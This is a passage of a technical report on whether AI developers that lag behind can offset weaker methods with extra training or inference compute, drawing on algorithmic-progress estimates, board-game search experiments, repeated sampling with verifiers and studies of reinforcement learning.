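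Training the new model probably took too much compute to confirm either forecast. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 3 × 10²³ FLOP would train a 27-billion-parameter model on only 1.9 trillion tokens. Alibaba used 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. With that many tokens, the new model would have taken about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is only slightly less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took and above the top of both intervals. A smaller model, or one that uses only some of its parameters for each token, may have reached the old level with much less compute.

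Epoch AI's separate capabilities index offers a better way to answer this question. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page ranks the model 10th of 142 at its release and joint 100th of 242 more recently. Many models now rank higher, but there is no reliable figure for the training compute of those that used the least.

### Differences between developers

Ho and colleagues' 2024 equation assumes that the quality of methods depends only on the date, so that all developers have equally good methods at any moment. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can distort the result. Suppose that developers with better methods train on less text because they can lead the market without more. Their models will do well despite the smaller amount of text, so text will look less useful than it is. The estimate of progress over time will then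 include improvements that came from more text. If the developers with the best methods instead use the most text, the equation will underestimate progress.

Whitfill also made a first guess at the size of the error. The yearly growth rate for data is h/β. Ho and colleagues had estimated β at about 0.04, but it is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed. Dividing by a number nine times too small makes the growth rate, though not the yearly factor, nine times too high. If the whole estimate were off by that much, compute needs would halve about every six years instead of every eight months, and a developer a year behind would need only about 12% more compute.

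Whitfill stresses that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper, but still believes the rate is several times a year because different approaches support it. He also compares two models without using such an equation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

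Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured the differences that worried Whitfill. They used training compute, release period and developer to explain the scores of 809 models on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Progress shared by all developers was 7.5-fold between the first period and the last. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the rate was roughly 3.4-fold a year.

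The gaps between developers were larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. After controlling for developer and date, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency still needed 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th. A developer's lag in months is therefore a poor guide to how much more compute it needs.

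The same data also help explain why published rates differ so much. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold in a little over two years, or about 6-fold a year. When small developers are included, it fell about 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year. The second rate is higher partly because a larger pool of developers contains more extreme cases.

### What the gains consist of

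A rate of 10 times a year is hard to reconcile with how little the models themselves seem to have changed. Anson Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a million-fold gain between two fairly similar designs. He attributes the gain to better data and to methods that help more at larger scale.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) divides the gains into five groups. He says he is not an expert on the subject, and his numbers are rough guesses.

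- **Core methods.** Apart from the Transformer itself and the better split between model size and text, architecture and training procedure have improved perhaps tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- **Longer inputs.** New kinds of attention let models handle much longer texts. Byrnes thinks this matters a lot but cannot put a number on it.
- **Engineering for particular hardware.** This saves money and time but has a ceiling, since no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time.
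- **Data.** Developers pay experts to write training material and use strong models to generate text for weaker ones.
- **New abilities.** Training for long reasoning, or for images, changes what a model can do at all, so Byrnes does not count it as efficiency.

Byrnes tested the account on nanochat, a small open project that trains a model matching GPT-2 for $73. OpenAI's original run in 2019 cost about $43,000. He splits the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from core methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from data. Only the core methods and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they give a 40-fold gain over seven years, or about 1.7 times a year, well below the lowest of the main estimates. But nanochat matches a very weak model, and methods that help only at large scale would hardly affect this result.

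One reader objected with a list of more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and Byrnes raised his figure for core methods from 3–5 to 10. Another argued that reasoning training should count as an efficiency gain because it lets a small model match a much larger one without it.

That last disagreement matters for a lagging developer. A rich company can buy expert data, and its engineers can learn to keep its chips busy. But if it lacks the reinforcement learning that makes models reason well, a larger pretraining run may be a very poor substitute, whatever the average yearly rate.

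### From a lag to a multiple

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a developer whose methods are m months behind needs r^(m/12) times as much compute to match the frontier. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep control of advanced AI, quotes the full range for r as 3 to 60.

| Yearly factor | Compute needed halves every | Multiple for a 7-month lag | Multiple for a 12-month lag |
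|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 1.9 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 3.8 | 10 |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 11 | 60 |

Suppose the leader trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. To match it, a developer one year behind would need 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the lowest rate, which a rich company might manage. At the highest rate, it would need 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is far beyond the largest training runs.

These multiples can mislead because they measure catch-up progress, which compares old and new methods at a capability the leader has already passed. A follower who arrives a year later needs less compute because it has read the published ideas, knows the goal is possible and can train on the outputs of stronger models. But a laggard trying to match today's best model with last year's methods faces the same multiple only if the newer methods reduce compute by the same factor at every level of capability.

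The true multiple could be smaller than the table suggests. Distillation raises the measured rate of progress without putting the laggard further behind, because it helps only with capabilities that already exist. The multiple could also be larger, since some gains grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* showed that estimates of the pace of progress in image recognition can vary about tenfold depending on the chosen level of performance. An early model might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach a demanding enough level.

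The Rosetta Stone equation gives a rough estimate of the compute a laggard would need. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. With methods frozen and k at 0.168, a developer would need e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26 times, the compute of last year's leading model to match this year's. A factor of about 6 makes up for the missing methods, and the remaining factor of about 4.5 matches the growth in the leader's training compute. The total is 16 with the highest value of k from the Llama families and nearly 100 with the lowest. Multiplying its compute by 6 is enough only if the laggard already has as much as the leader.

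Hardly anyone has tested this directly, because it would mean spending a frontier budget on an outdated method. The closest evidence comes from pairs of models from different developers that reached the same level at about the same time. By Scher's account, Grok 3 used roughly ten times as much training compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out about a week later and scored in the same band. Grok 4 used about five times as much as GPT-5. The compute figures are outside estimates, and models with similar index scores can differ greatly on particular tasks. Still, in both cases a developer that seems to have had weaker methods reached the leaders' level by using five to ten times as much compute.

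## Trading training for search in board games

Board games allow a more direct test than comparisons between companies' models. Researchers can vary how much they train a program and how long it searches before each move, then measure the result by playing matches. The usual measure is the Elo rating, which is calculated from match results. A player rated 200 points above its opponent should score about 76%, and one rated 400 points above about 91%.

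### How tree search works

Each possible move in a game leads to a new position with its own possible moves, so the continuations spread out like the branches of a tree. Following them all would take far too long. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, selects branches using a neural network trained on games the program plays against itself. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a small chess program of this kind. On each turn, it works as follows:

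1. The network gives every legal move a probability and scores the position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).
2. The program follows promising moves through positions it has already examined until it reaches a new one.
3. The network scores the new position. If the game has ended there, the program uses the actual result.
4. The program adds this score to the average for every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves, and returns to the start.
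5. After a set number of rounds, it plays the move it has examined most often.

In step 2, the program picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average score so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the current position and n is the number of visits to the move. The constant c, which Braun set to 1.5 for training, controls how much the program explores. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to a capture that wins a pawn and 0.2 to a quieter move. After 100 visits, the program has tried the capture 80 times and found a dangerous reply, which lowered the capture's average score to 0.10. It has tried the quieter move 19 times, with an average of 0.15. The formula gives 0.21 for the capture and 0.30 for the quieter move, so the program tries the quieter move next.

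Training uses the same search. The network learns to predict which moves the search favored and who won the game, and a better network improves later searches. Braun estimates that the final training run, which took two and a half days and cost $43 in rented hardware, involved about 100 billion rounds of search.

The table shows how the finished program's rating depends on the number of rounds per move. The last column is for a network 13 times smaller, which Braun trained on data from the larger network's games.

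| Rounds of search per move | Full network | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | not tested |
| 100 | 2,456 | not tested |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | not tested |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 2,697 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 2,873 |

The first 100 rounds of search add about 800 points, and the last tenfold increase adds 137. The smaller network needs 100,000 rounds to play roughly as well as the larger one does with 1,000. Each of its rounds takes less machine time, but the reduction is smaller than the difference in size suggests. An earlier small network needed 850 rounds to tie with a larger one that used 64, but it could complete only 186 in the time the larger one took to run its 64. It therefore needed about 4.6 times as much machine time to play equally well.

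### Ten times less training, 15 times more search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how training trades off against search. Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The rules work on a board of any size, so he could make the game harder by enlarging the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style players on boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

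On every board size, each tenfold increase in training compute added the same number of Elo points until play was close to perfect. Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024).

Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes per move. A node is one position in the search tree, and his standard setting was 64. A player with ten times more training needed about 15 times less search to play equally well. This trade-off ended at one node per move, where search could not be reduced further.

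Suppose a leader's player searches 32 nodes per move. A laggard's player with a tenth of the training would need 32 × 15 = 480 nodes per move, just within the range Jones tested. With a hundredth of the training, it would need 7,200, far outside that range. If the rate held from 1 node to 512, search could make up for about a 200-fold difference in training.

All of Jones's players used the same methods, so the result applies most directly to a developer that is short of training compute. If weaker methods have the same effect as less training, the result also gives a rough estimate for a developer with weaker methods. If that developer needs five times the leader's training compute to produce an equally strong player, but trains with only as much as the leader, it would need about 6.6 times as much search on every move to match the leader.

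### How far each technique can go

In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how far several techniques can trade training compute against inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reprints their estimates as powers of ten, and the table shows them as multiples.

| Technique | Largest range in training | Largest range in inference | Effect of scale |
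|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16-fold | 5-fold | None |
| Tree search | 40-fold | 40-fold | Range suddenly approaches zero near perfect performance |
| Pruning (removing parts of a finished network) | about 10-fold | about 10-fold | Range grows slightly |
| Many attempts, cheap checking | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | Range grows |
| Many attempts, expensive checking | 10-fold | 28-fold | None |

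Villalobos and Atkinson gave no figures for step-by-step reasoning. As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique to cut either training or inference compute about tenfold, while raising the other by somewhat more than tenfold. Developers can often combine techniques to extend the range of this tradeoff.

The tree search estimate implies that search compute can replace training compute at about one for one. That is slightly better than the rate Jones found, but it holds over a shorter range than his 512 nodes would suggest. The collapse of this exchange near perfect play matters more to a lagging developer. A weaker player can match one of middling strength by searching longer, but not one that hardly ever makes a mistake.

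Even where search can replace training, doing so may use more total compute than necessary. Epoch AI considers a developer that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If a tenfold increase in training allows a tenfold cut in inference, the developer can get the same performance with 10 units of each, for a total of 20 instead of 101. More generally, if multiplying training by 10^β allows the developer to divide inference by 10^α, total compute is lowest when training receives a share α/(α + β). At Jones's rate, β is 1 and α is about 1.18, so about 54% should go to training and 46% to search. A laggard that uses far more compute on search than on training would save compute by training longer.

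### Old chess programs on new machines

A laggard may also be using outdated methods, a case researchers can test in chess because old programs still run. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) proposed two matches between an old program and a new one and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. The first would measure how little compute the new program needs to beat the old one running on its usual hardware. The second would measure how much compute the old program needs to beat the new one running on modern hardware. The ratio of the old program's compute to the new program's could be much larger in the second match, because programmers design each program for the computers of its time.

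In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), forum user hippke reported several such matches. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, similarly priced processors became only about eight times faster at running Stockfish. That speedup closed 30% to 50% of the rating gap, depending on which ratings are used.

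Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s, had to examine 16 million positions per move to match Stockfish 13 examining 20,000, or about 800 times as many. Averaged over the years between the programs, the two results imply that the compute needed fell by a factor of only about 1.5 and 1.3 a year, well below the estimates of 3 to 60 for language models.

However, hippke got the 800-fold figure by slowing Stockfish down to Rebel's level, which is easier than raising Rebel to Stockfish's. On equal modern hardware, Rebel played 1,911 games against Stockfish, drew 18 and lost the rest, which puts it about 941 rating points behind. Rebel had already gained about 274 points from running with some 200 times more compute than it had on a 1990s home computer. That gain is approximate because the starting ratings come from different lists. At that rate, roughly 120 points for each tenfold increase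 in compute, Rebel would need tens of millions of times more compute to catch up. This is probably an underestimate, because each further increase adds fewer points.

In a comment on Christiano's post, hippke estimated that doubling compute adds about 300 points when a program has very little compute, and about 30 after about ten doublings. For two leading programs of the 2010s, the gain per doubling fell below 70 points between one and four million positions per move. A modern home computer can examine that many in a fraction of a second, so a lagging developer who runs an old program on one already has the largest gains that extra compute can bring.

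Weaker evidence comes from a chess forum. In *The future of computer chess*, syzygy (2025) discussed another user's match in which Fruit 2.1, a well-regarded program from 2005, lost heavily to a 2020 version of Stockfish despite having 1,000 times as much thinking time.

The historical correlation between computing power and chess strength overstates the contribution of compute, because software improved over the same decades. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength. But when hippke varied the hardware and kept the program the same, compute explained only 23% of the gap between Rebel in the 1990s and Stockfish today.

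Thompson and colleagues also explain why looking further ahead takes so much computation. If each player always has ten possible moves, a program that looks four moves ahead must consider 10,000 positions, and one that looks six moves ahead must consider a million. Better programs avoid much of this work by discarding poor moves early and judging positions more accurately. Since version 12, Stockfish has used a neural network to score positions, so part of its lead over the older programs comes from training.

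The effect of a missing method is even clearer in Go. In another comment on Christiano's post, a reader with experience of Go programs pointed out that KataGo, a modern program with a trained network, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with practically no search. Older programs without such networks could not reach that level even on large computing clusters. They used much the same kind of tree search as modern programs and lacked only the network to guide it.

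### From games to language

Tree search benefits from three features of board games. The rules determine which moves are legal and what position follows each one, so a program can look ahead without guessing. Trying a move takes almost no compute. Every game ends in a definite result, which gives the program a reliable score to learn from.

Search takes far less compute in chess than in a language model. The convolutional network in Braun's program applies most of its 6.3 million parameters once to each of the 64 squares, so scoring a position takes roughly 8 × 10⁸ FLOP. A move with 100,000 rounds of search then takes about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP, less than a language model with 70 billion parameters uses to write one 1,000-token answer. Following a hundred lines of reasoning to the end would take such a model over a hundred times more compute than the deepest chess search in Braun's study.

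Language also has far more branches than chess. After one move by each player, a chess game can be in any of 400 positions. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can add two tokens to a text in ten billion ways, although most are nonsense.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried tree search while developing its reasoning model R1. The company divided answers into smaller parts, used a second model to score the partial answers and trained both models on what the search found. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the disappointing results to the number of possible continuations and the difficulty of training a model to score each step. Search could still improve answers if a good scoring model already existed, but DeepSeek did not reproduce the cycle of search and training that made AlphaZero strong.

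The trouble seems to lie more in the tasks than in language models. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), DeepMind researchers trained language models to predict the results of moves and score positions in several board games. Adding tree search raised the models' ratings by about 300 points, even with a fairly small search budget. The researchers also trained a model on records of searches so it could carry out a similar search within one long answer.

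Developers of general language models have mostly taken this second route, training a model to reason at length instead of running a separate search program. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built poker programs, describes how working times have grown in his lecture *RL for LLMs* (2026). OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, worked for seconds and its successor, o3, for minutes, while systems built around current models can run for days or weeks.

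The exchange rate from Hex therefore cannot be applied to language models. The general pattern may carry over better, with extra inference helping most when a system has had little of it and helping less as the performance target rises. Epoch AI's table, which covers both games and language models, also suggests that the range of the trade-off depends heavily on how easily a developer can check an answer. Computer-checked proofs and programs with good tests are the closest to a finished game, since software can judge the final result with little compute. But a half-written proof has no equivalent of a chess position's score, so a developer may have to let the model finish many attempts before learning whether any of them works.

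## Many attempts by a weak model when a checker picks the winner

A developer can have a model attempt the same problem many times and keep any answer that passes a check. This requires a verifier, such as a unit test or a proof checker, that can tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how far repeated attempts can raise the results of weak models.

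Their best-known result comes from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues from the code-sharing site GitHub. For each issue, a model gets a description of the problem and the project's code, which it must edit so that the project's tests pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. At the time, the record for a single attempt was 43%, held by a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

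Brown and colleagues also gave two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model 10,000 attempts per problem on four other sets: school word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH), formal proofs and programming contests. The attempts all started from the same prompt and differed only because the model picks its tokens partly at random. GPT-4o beat the Llama and DeepSeek models on every set they tried when each model had one attempt per problem, but with enough attempts all three weaker models solved more problems than GPT-4o did in one.

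The comparison favours the weaker models in two ways. First, GPT-4o had only one attempt, although its owner could also sample it repeatedly. Second, the researchers picked the winning attempts on SWE-bench Lite with the same tests used to grade the benchmark, whereas a programmer with a new bug would usually have to write such tests first. For the word problems, they likewise compared each final answer with the known correct one, which nobody has for an unsolved problem.

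Even good tests are sometimes wrong. The tests gave inconsistent results on the same code for 11.3% of the software issues, though excluding these issues hardly changed the overall result. In the programming contests, the tests rejected at least one supposedly correct solution for 35 of the 122 problems checked.

### Coverage on one problem and on many

Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

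1 − (1 − p)^k

If a weak model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, at least one of 250 independent attempts will succeed about 92% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, 250 attempts will produce a success only about 2.5% of the time, and reaching 92% takes about 25,000 attempts.

The chance that every attempt at a given problem fails shrinks exponentially as attempts are added. Coverage of a whole benchmark rises much more gradually, often over four orders of magnitude in the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute this difference to the benchmark's mix of easy and hard problems. The table shows the effect for an invented benchmark with equal numbers of problems at four levels of difficulty.

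| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| **Whole benchmark** | **3%** | **19%** | **43%** | **68%** | **91%** |

Each row rises steeply and then levels off, but the rows do so at different numbers of attempts. Their average rises by roughly 25 points with each tenfold increase in attempts after the first.

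*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation of the general rule. Let f(p) describe how common each success probability is in the benchmark. The expected share of unsolved problems after k attempts is

1 − pass@k = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

For large k, only problems with a tiny p remain unsolved, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk). If f(p) is roughly c·p^(b−1) near zero, the integral comes to c·Γ(b)·k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function, a constant for any given b. The unsolved share then falls as a power of k. With b at 0.5, ten times as many attempts remove 68% of the remaining failures. With b at 0.1, where far more problems are nearly impossible, they remove only 21%. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a benchmark follows this power law only if its hardest problems are distributed this way.

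A developer can use this to predict the value of extra attempts before running them. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution of success probabilities to the results of a limited number of attempts and calculated the exponent from it. In tests on artificial data, this method was as accurate as fitting the coverage curve directly and used 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute. The forecast still depends on the assumed shape of the distribution at probabilities too small to measure.

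### What the attempts cost

Weak models are often much cheaper per attempt. Brown and colleagues compared the prices of three models on SWE-bench Lite, all using the same software for reading and editing code.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

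Five attempts by the weak model solved more issues than one attempt by either strong model, at less than a third of the price. But the 56% result took 250 attempts. At the same price per attempt, those would cost $540, more than ten times as much as Claude, for about twice as many solved issues. Stopping at the first success would save money, but the 44% of issues that were never solved would still use all 250 attempts, at a cost of nearly $240.

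Prices include the seller's margin, so Brown and colleagues also compared the inference compute of the two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. For any fixed amount of compute, the small model had higher coverage on the word problems, the harder mathematics and the formal proofs. On the programming contests, the large model was almost always the better choice.

Their fitted curves show why. The curves approximate coverage after k attempts as exp(a·k^b), with both a and b negative. For the programming contests, a is −3.88 for the small model and −2.52 for the large one, while b is −0.11 for both. The small model matches a single attempt by the large one when 3.88·k^(−0.11) = 2.52, or after about 50 attempts. Each of these takes roughly a ninth of the compute of a large-model attempt, so matching the large model takes nearly six times as much compute. On MATH, the same calculation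 gives about four attempts, which together use less than half the large model's compute.

Because b is the same for both models in the programming contests, the small model needs about 50 times as many attempts as the larger one at every level of coverage. Brown and colleagues saw a similar pattern within other model families, where the coverage curves had much the same shape on a logarithmic scale but started at different points. A laggard can therefore match a leader who samples once by making repeated attempts, but if the leader samples ten times, the laggard needs ten times as many attempts too.

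The advantage of a small model can also shrink as the budget grows. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) compared two of Google's Gemma 2 models, giving the 9-billion-parameter model three attempts for each attempt by the 27-billion-parameter model. On MATH, the smaller model's lead in coverage fell from 11 points with three attempts against one to 6 points with 30 against ten. On the school word problems, the lead fell from 8 points to 1. The smaller model also reached correct answers through faulty reasoning more often, by 7 points on MATH.

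Bansal and colleagues used the correct attempts as training data. For the same sampling compute, models trained on the smaller model's solutions did better than models trained on the larger model's. A lagging developer with a reliable verifier can also generate hundreds of attempts per training task and train on the correct ones, so that the new model needs fewer attempts on later tasks.

### Training a model that will make many attempts

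Train-to-Test scaling is Roberts and colleagues' method for planning a training run around repeated attempts. The developer has separate compute budgets for training and inference, and chooses the number of parameters N, training tokens D and attempts k. Training takes 6ND operations and k attempts take 2Nk per answer token, so under fixed budgets, the choice of N determines D and k.

Roberts and colleagues add a term for repeated attempts to the usual formula for loss:

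L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

A smaller model makes the second term worse, but it leaves compute for more training text and more attempts, which improve the third and fourth. A second version of the method predicts coverage directly, accounting for differences in problem difficulty. Both versions support training a much smaller model on far more text than usual.

To test the recommendation, the team trained 21 additional small models on unusually large amounts of text. One task was to supply the last word of a passage. With compute budgets of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per answer token, the best of these models reached 49.9% coverage, while the best conventionally trained model reached 27.3%. By the formulas above, the small model, with 37 million parameters, was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and had 27 attempts at each question. The conventional model,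 with 455 million parameters, was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter and had two attempts.

The small models won on all eight tasks, although on one set of school science questions the scores were only 0.14% and 0.07%. After the models were trained further on examples of the tasks, the recommended amount of training text fell somewhat but stayed well above the usual level. Developers already train small models this way to make each answer cheaper. Google, for example, trained Gemma-7B on 6 trillion tokens, about 857 per parameter.

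The models were all small, the tasks were simple, and none of the training used reinforcement learning. Coverage counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, so the recommendation depends on a perfect verifier. Where the recommendation applies, it helps a laggard that has not yet trained its model, but a leader can follow it too.

### With and without reinforcement learning

A lagging developer may lack a method rather than compute. One important recent method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a verifier decides which of the model's attempts to reward. Researchers can test whether repeated attempts can replace this training by comparing the base model with the trained version.

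Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, across several model families in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025). The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

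The base model could solve nearly every problem that a trained model could. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not add new ones. If training raises the chance of success on a problem from 1% to 50%, a developer without the method can reach the same 50% by giving the base model 69 attempts. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 solved a larger share of problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

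Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that a base model often reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. This is especially likely on AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Guessing at random 1,024 times per problem would produce the right answer to about 64% of the problems. When Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also sound, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 competitions up to 1,024 attempts.

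Guessing explains only part of the result, though. Wen and colleagues found that training helped less on two easier sets and not at all on Minerva, and they used a fairly small language model to judge the reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked some answers by hand and found that the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 very hard school problems it had answered correctly. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

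A second objection concerns how developers train models. During reinforcement learning, a model typically makes about eight attempts at each problem. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that one success in eight suggests a per-attempt success rate p of around 1/8, at which at least one of 256 attempts is almost certain to succeed. More training on that problem cannot raise its coverage, but makes the model's attempts more alike. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised single-attempt success from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered coverage with 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%.

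When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, coverage rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Even ordinary training let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others. Some of the new successes may already have been within the base model's ability, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

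*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion. The team wrote puzzles in an invented programming language, based on an old game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen solutions in its training text. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing, because it never produced one. The team first rewarded partial solutions according to how many tests they passed, then switched to rewarding only complete ones. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved every puzzle.

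The original model failed all 12,800 attempts, which suggests that its average chance of success was below about one in 4,000. Matching the trained model by sampling alone would have taken thousands of attempts per puzzle at best. But the result depends on tests that give partial credit and on a narrow family of puzzles that share a strategy the model can discover.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning slightly increased coverage for models that use tools. Each question required the agent to look up one fact and use it to search for the next. With 64 attempts per question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 questions and the base model solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

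The dispute continued in November 2026, when *What Broke & Why* (2026) reported another crossover. Training a 14-billion-parameter model raised single-attempt success by 2.1 points but lowered coverage with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. Two surveys, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), conclude that the outcome depends on the base model and the task. The second also stresses the length of training, citing a long run that kept extending what a model could solve on some tasks but not on others.

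The evidence suggests that many attempts by a base model can replace short reinforcement learning runs on familiar kinds of problems, if the lagging developer has a verifier. But most published experiments use small or medium-sized models, so they provide little evidence about the much larger training runs at leading companies.

### Problems out of reach

Sampling can only bring out answers that a model already has some chance of producing. A language model gives almost any sequence of tokens a probability above zero, but the probability of a correct answer can be so small that no practical number of attempts is enough. Brown and colleagues tested Pythia, an older family of small models. On MATH, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. In the programming contests, none of the eight Pythia models solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts.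 The researchers suspect that the models' training text contained too little code.

On long problems, p can be tiny even when each step is manageable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving simple skills until a model can combine them. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and a model must get all of them right. If an older model gets each step right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If a newer model gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 12% of attempts. The older model would then need over 100,000 times as many attempts, and each further step would multiply that ratio by 1.8. A verifier that could check each step separately would make most of these extra attempts unnecessary.

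Epoch AI looked for this limit on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* extrapolated from 32 runs of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025. Going from 32 to 64 attempts would have added only about half a percentage point, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would solve less than 50% of the problems however many attempts it had. As a check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

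A thousand failures mean the average chance of success on those ten problems was probably below 0.3%. Several thousand more attempts might have produced a success, so the 50% limit is a rough guess. Still, a later model reached about the same level without such a search. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems in the first three tiers that OpenAI had solutions to, and 42% of those it lacked solutions to.

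Repeated attempts did more to close the gap between two versions of the same model. On the fourth and hardest tier, GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the problems at least once in ten attempts, the same share that GPT-5.4 Pro solved in its standard evaluation. But Epoch AI already had the answers and could recognise a correct attempt. A mathematician who ran GPT-5.4 ten times on an open problem would still need a way to choose among the answers.

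## Voting, graders and ensembles when no checker exists

Most tasks have no proof checker or answer key. Someone with ten drafts of a legal argument or ten fixes for an untested program must find another way to choose among them, and extra attempts help only if they choose well. The selection gap is the difference between coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) and the share for which the developer picks a correct attempt.

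### Majority voting

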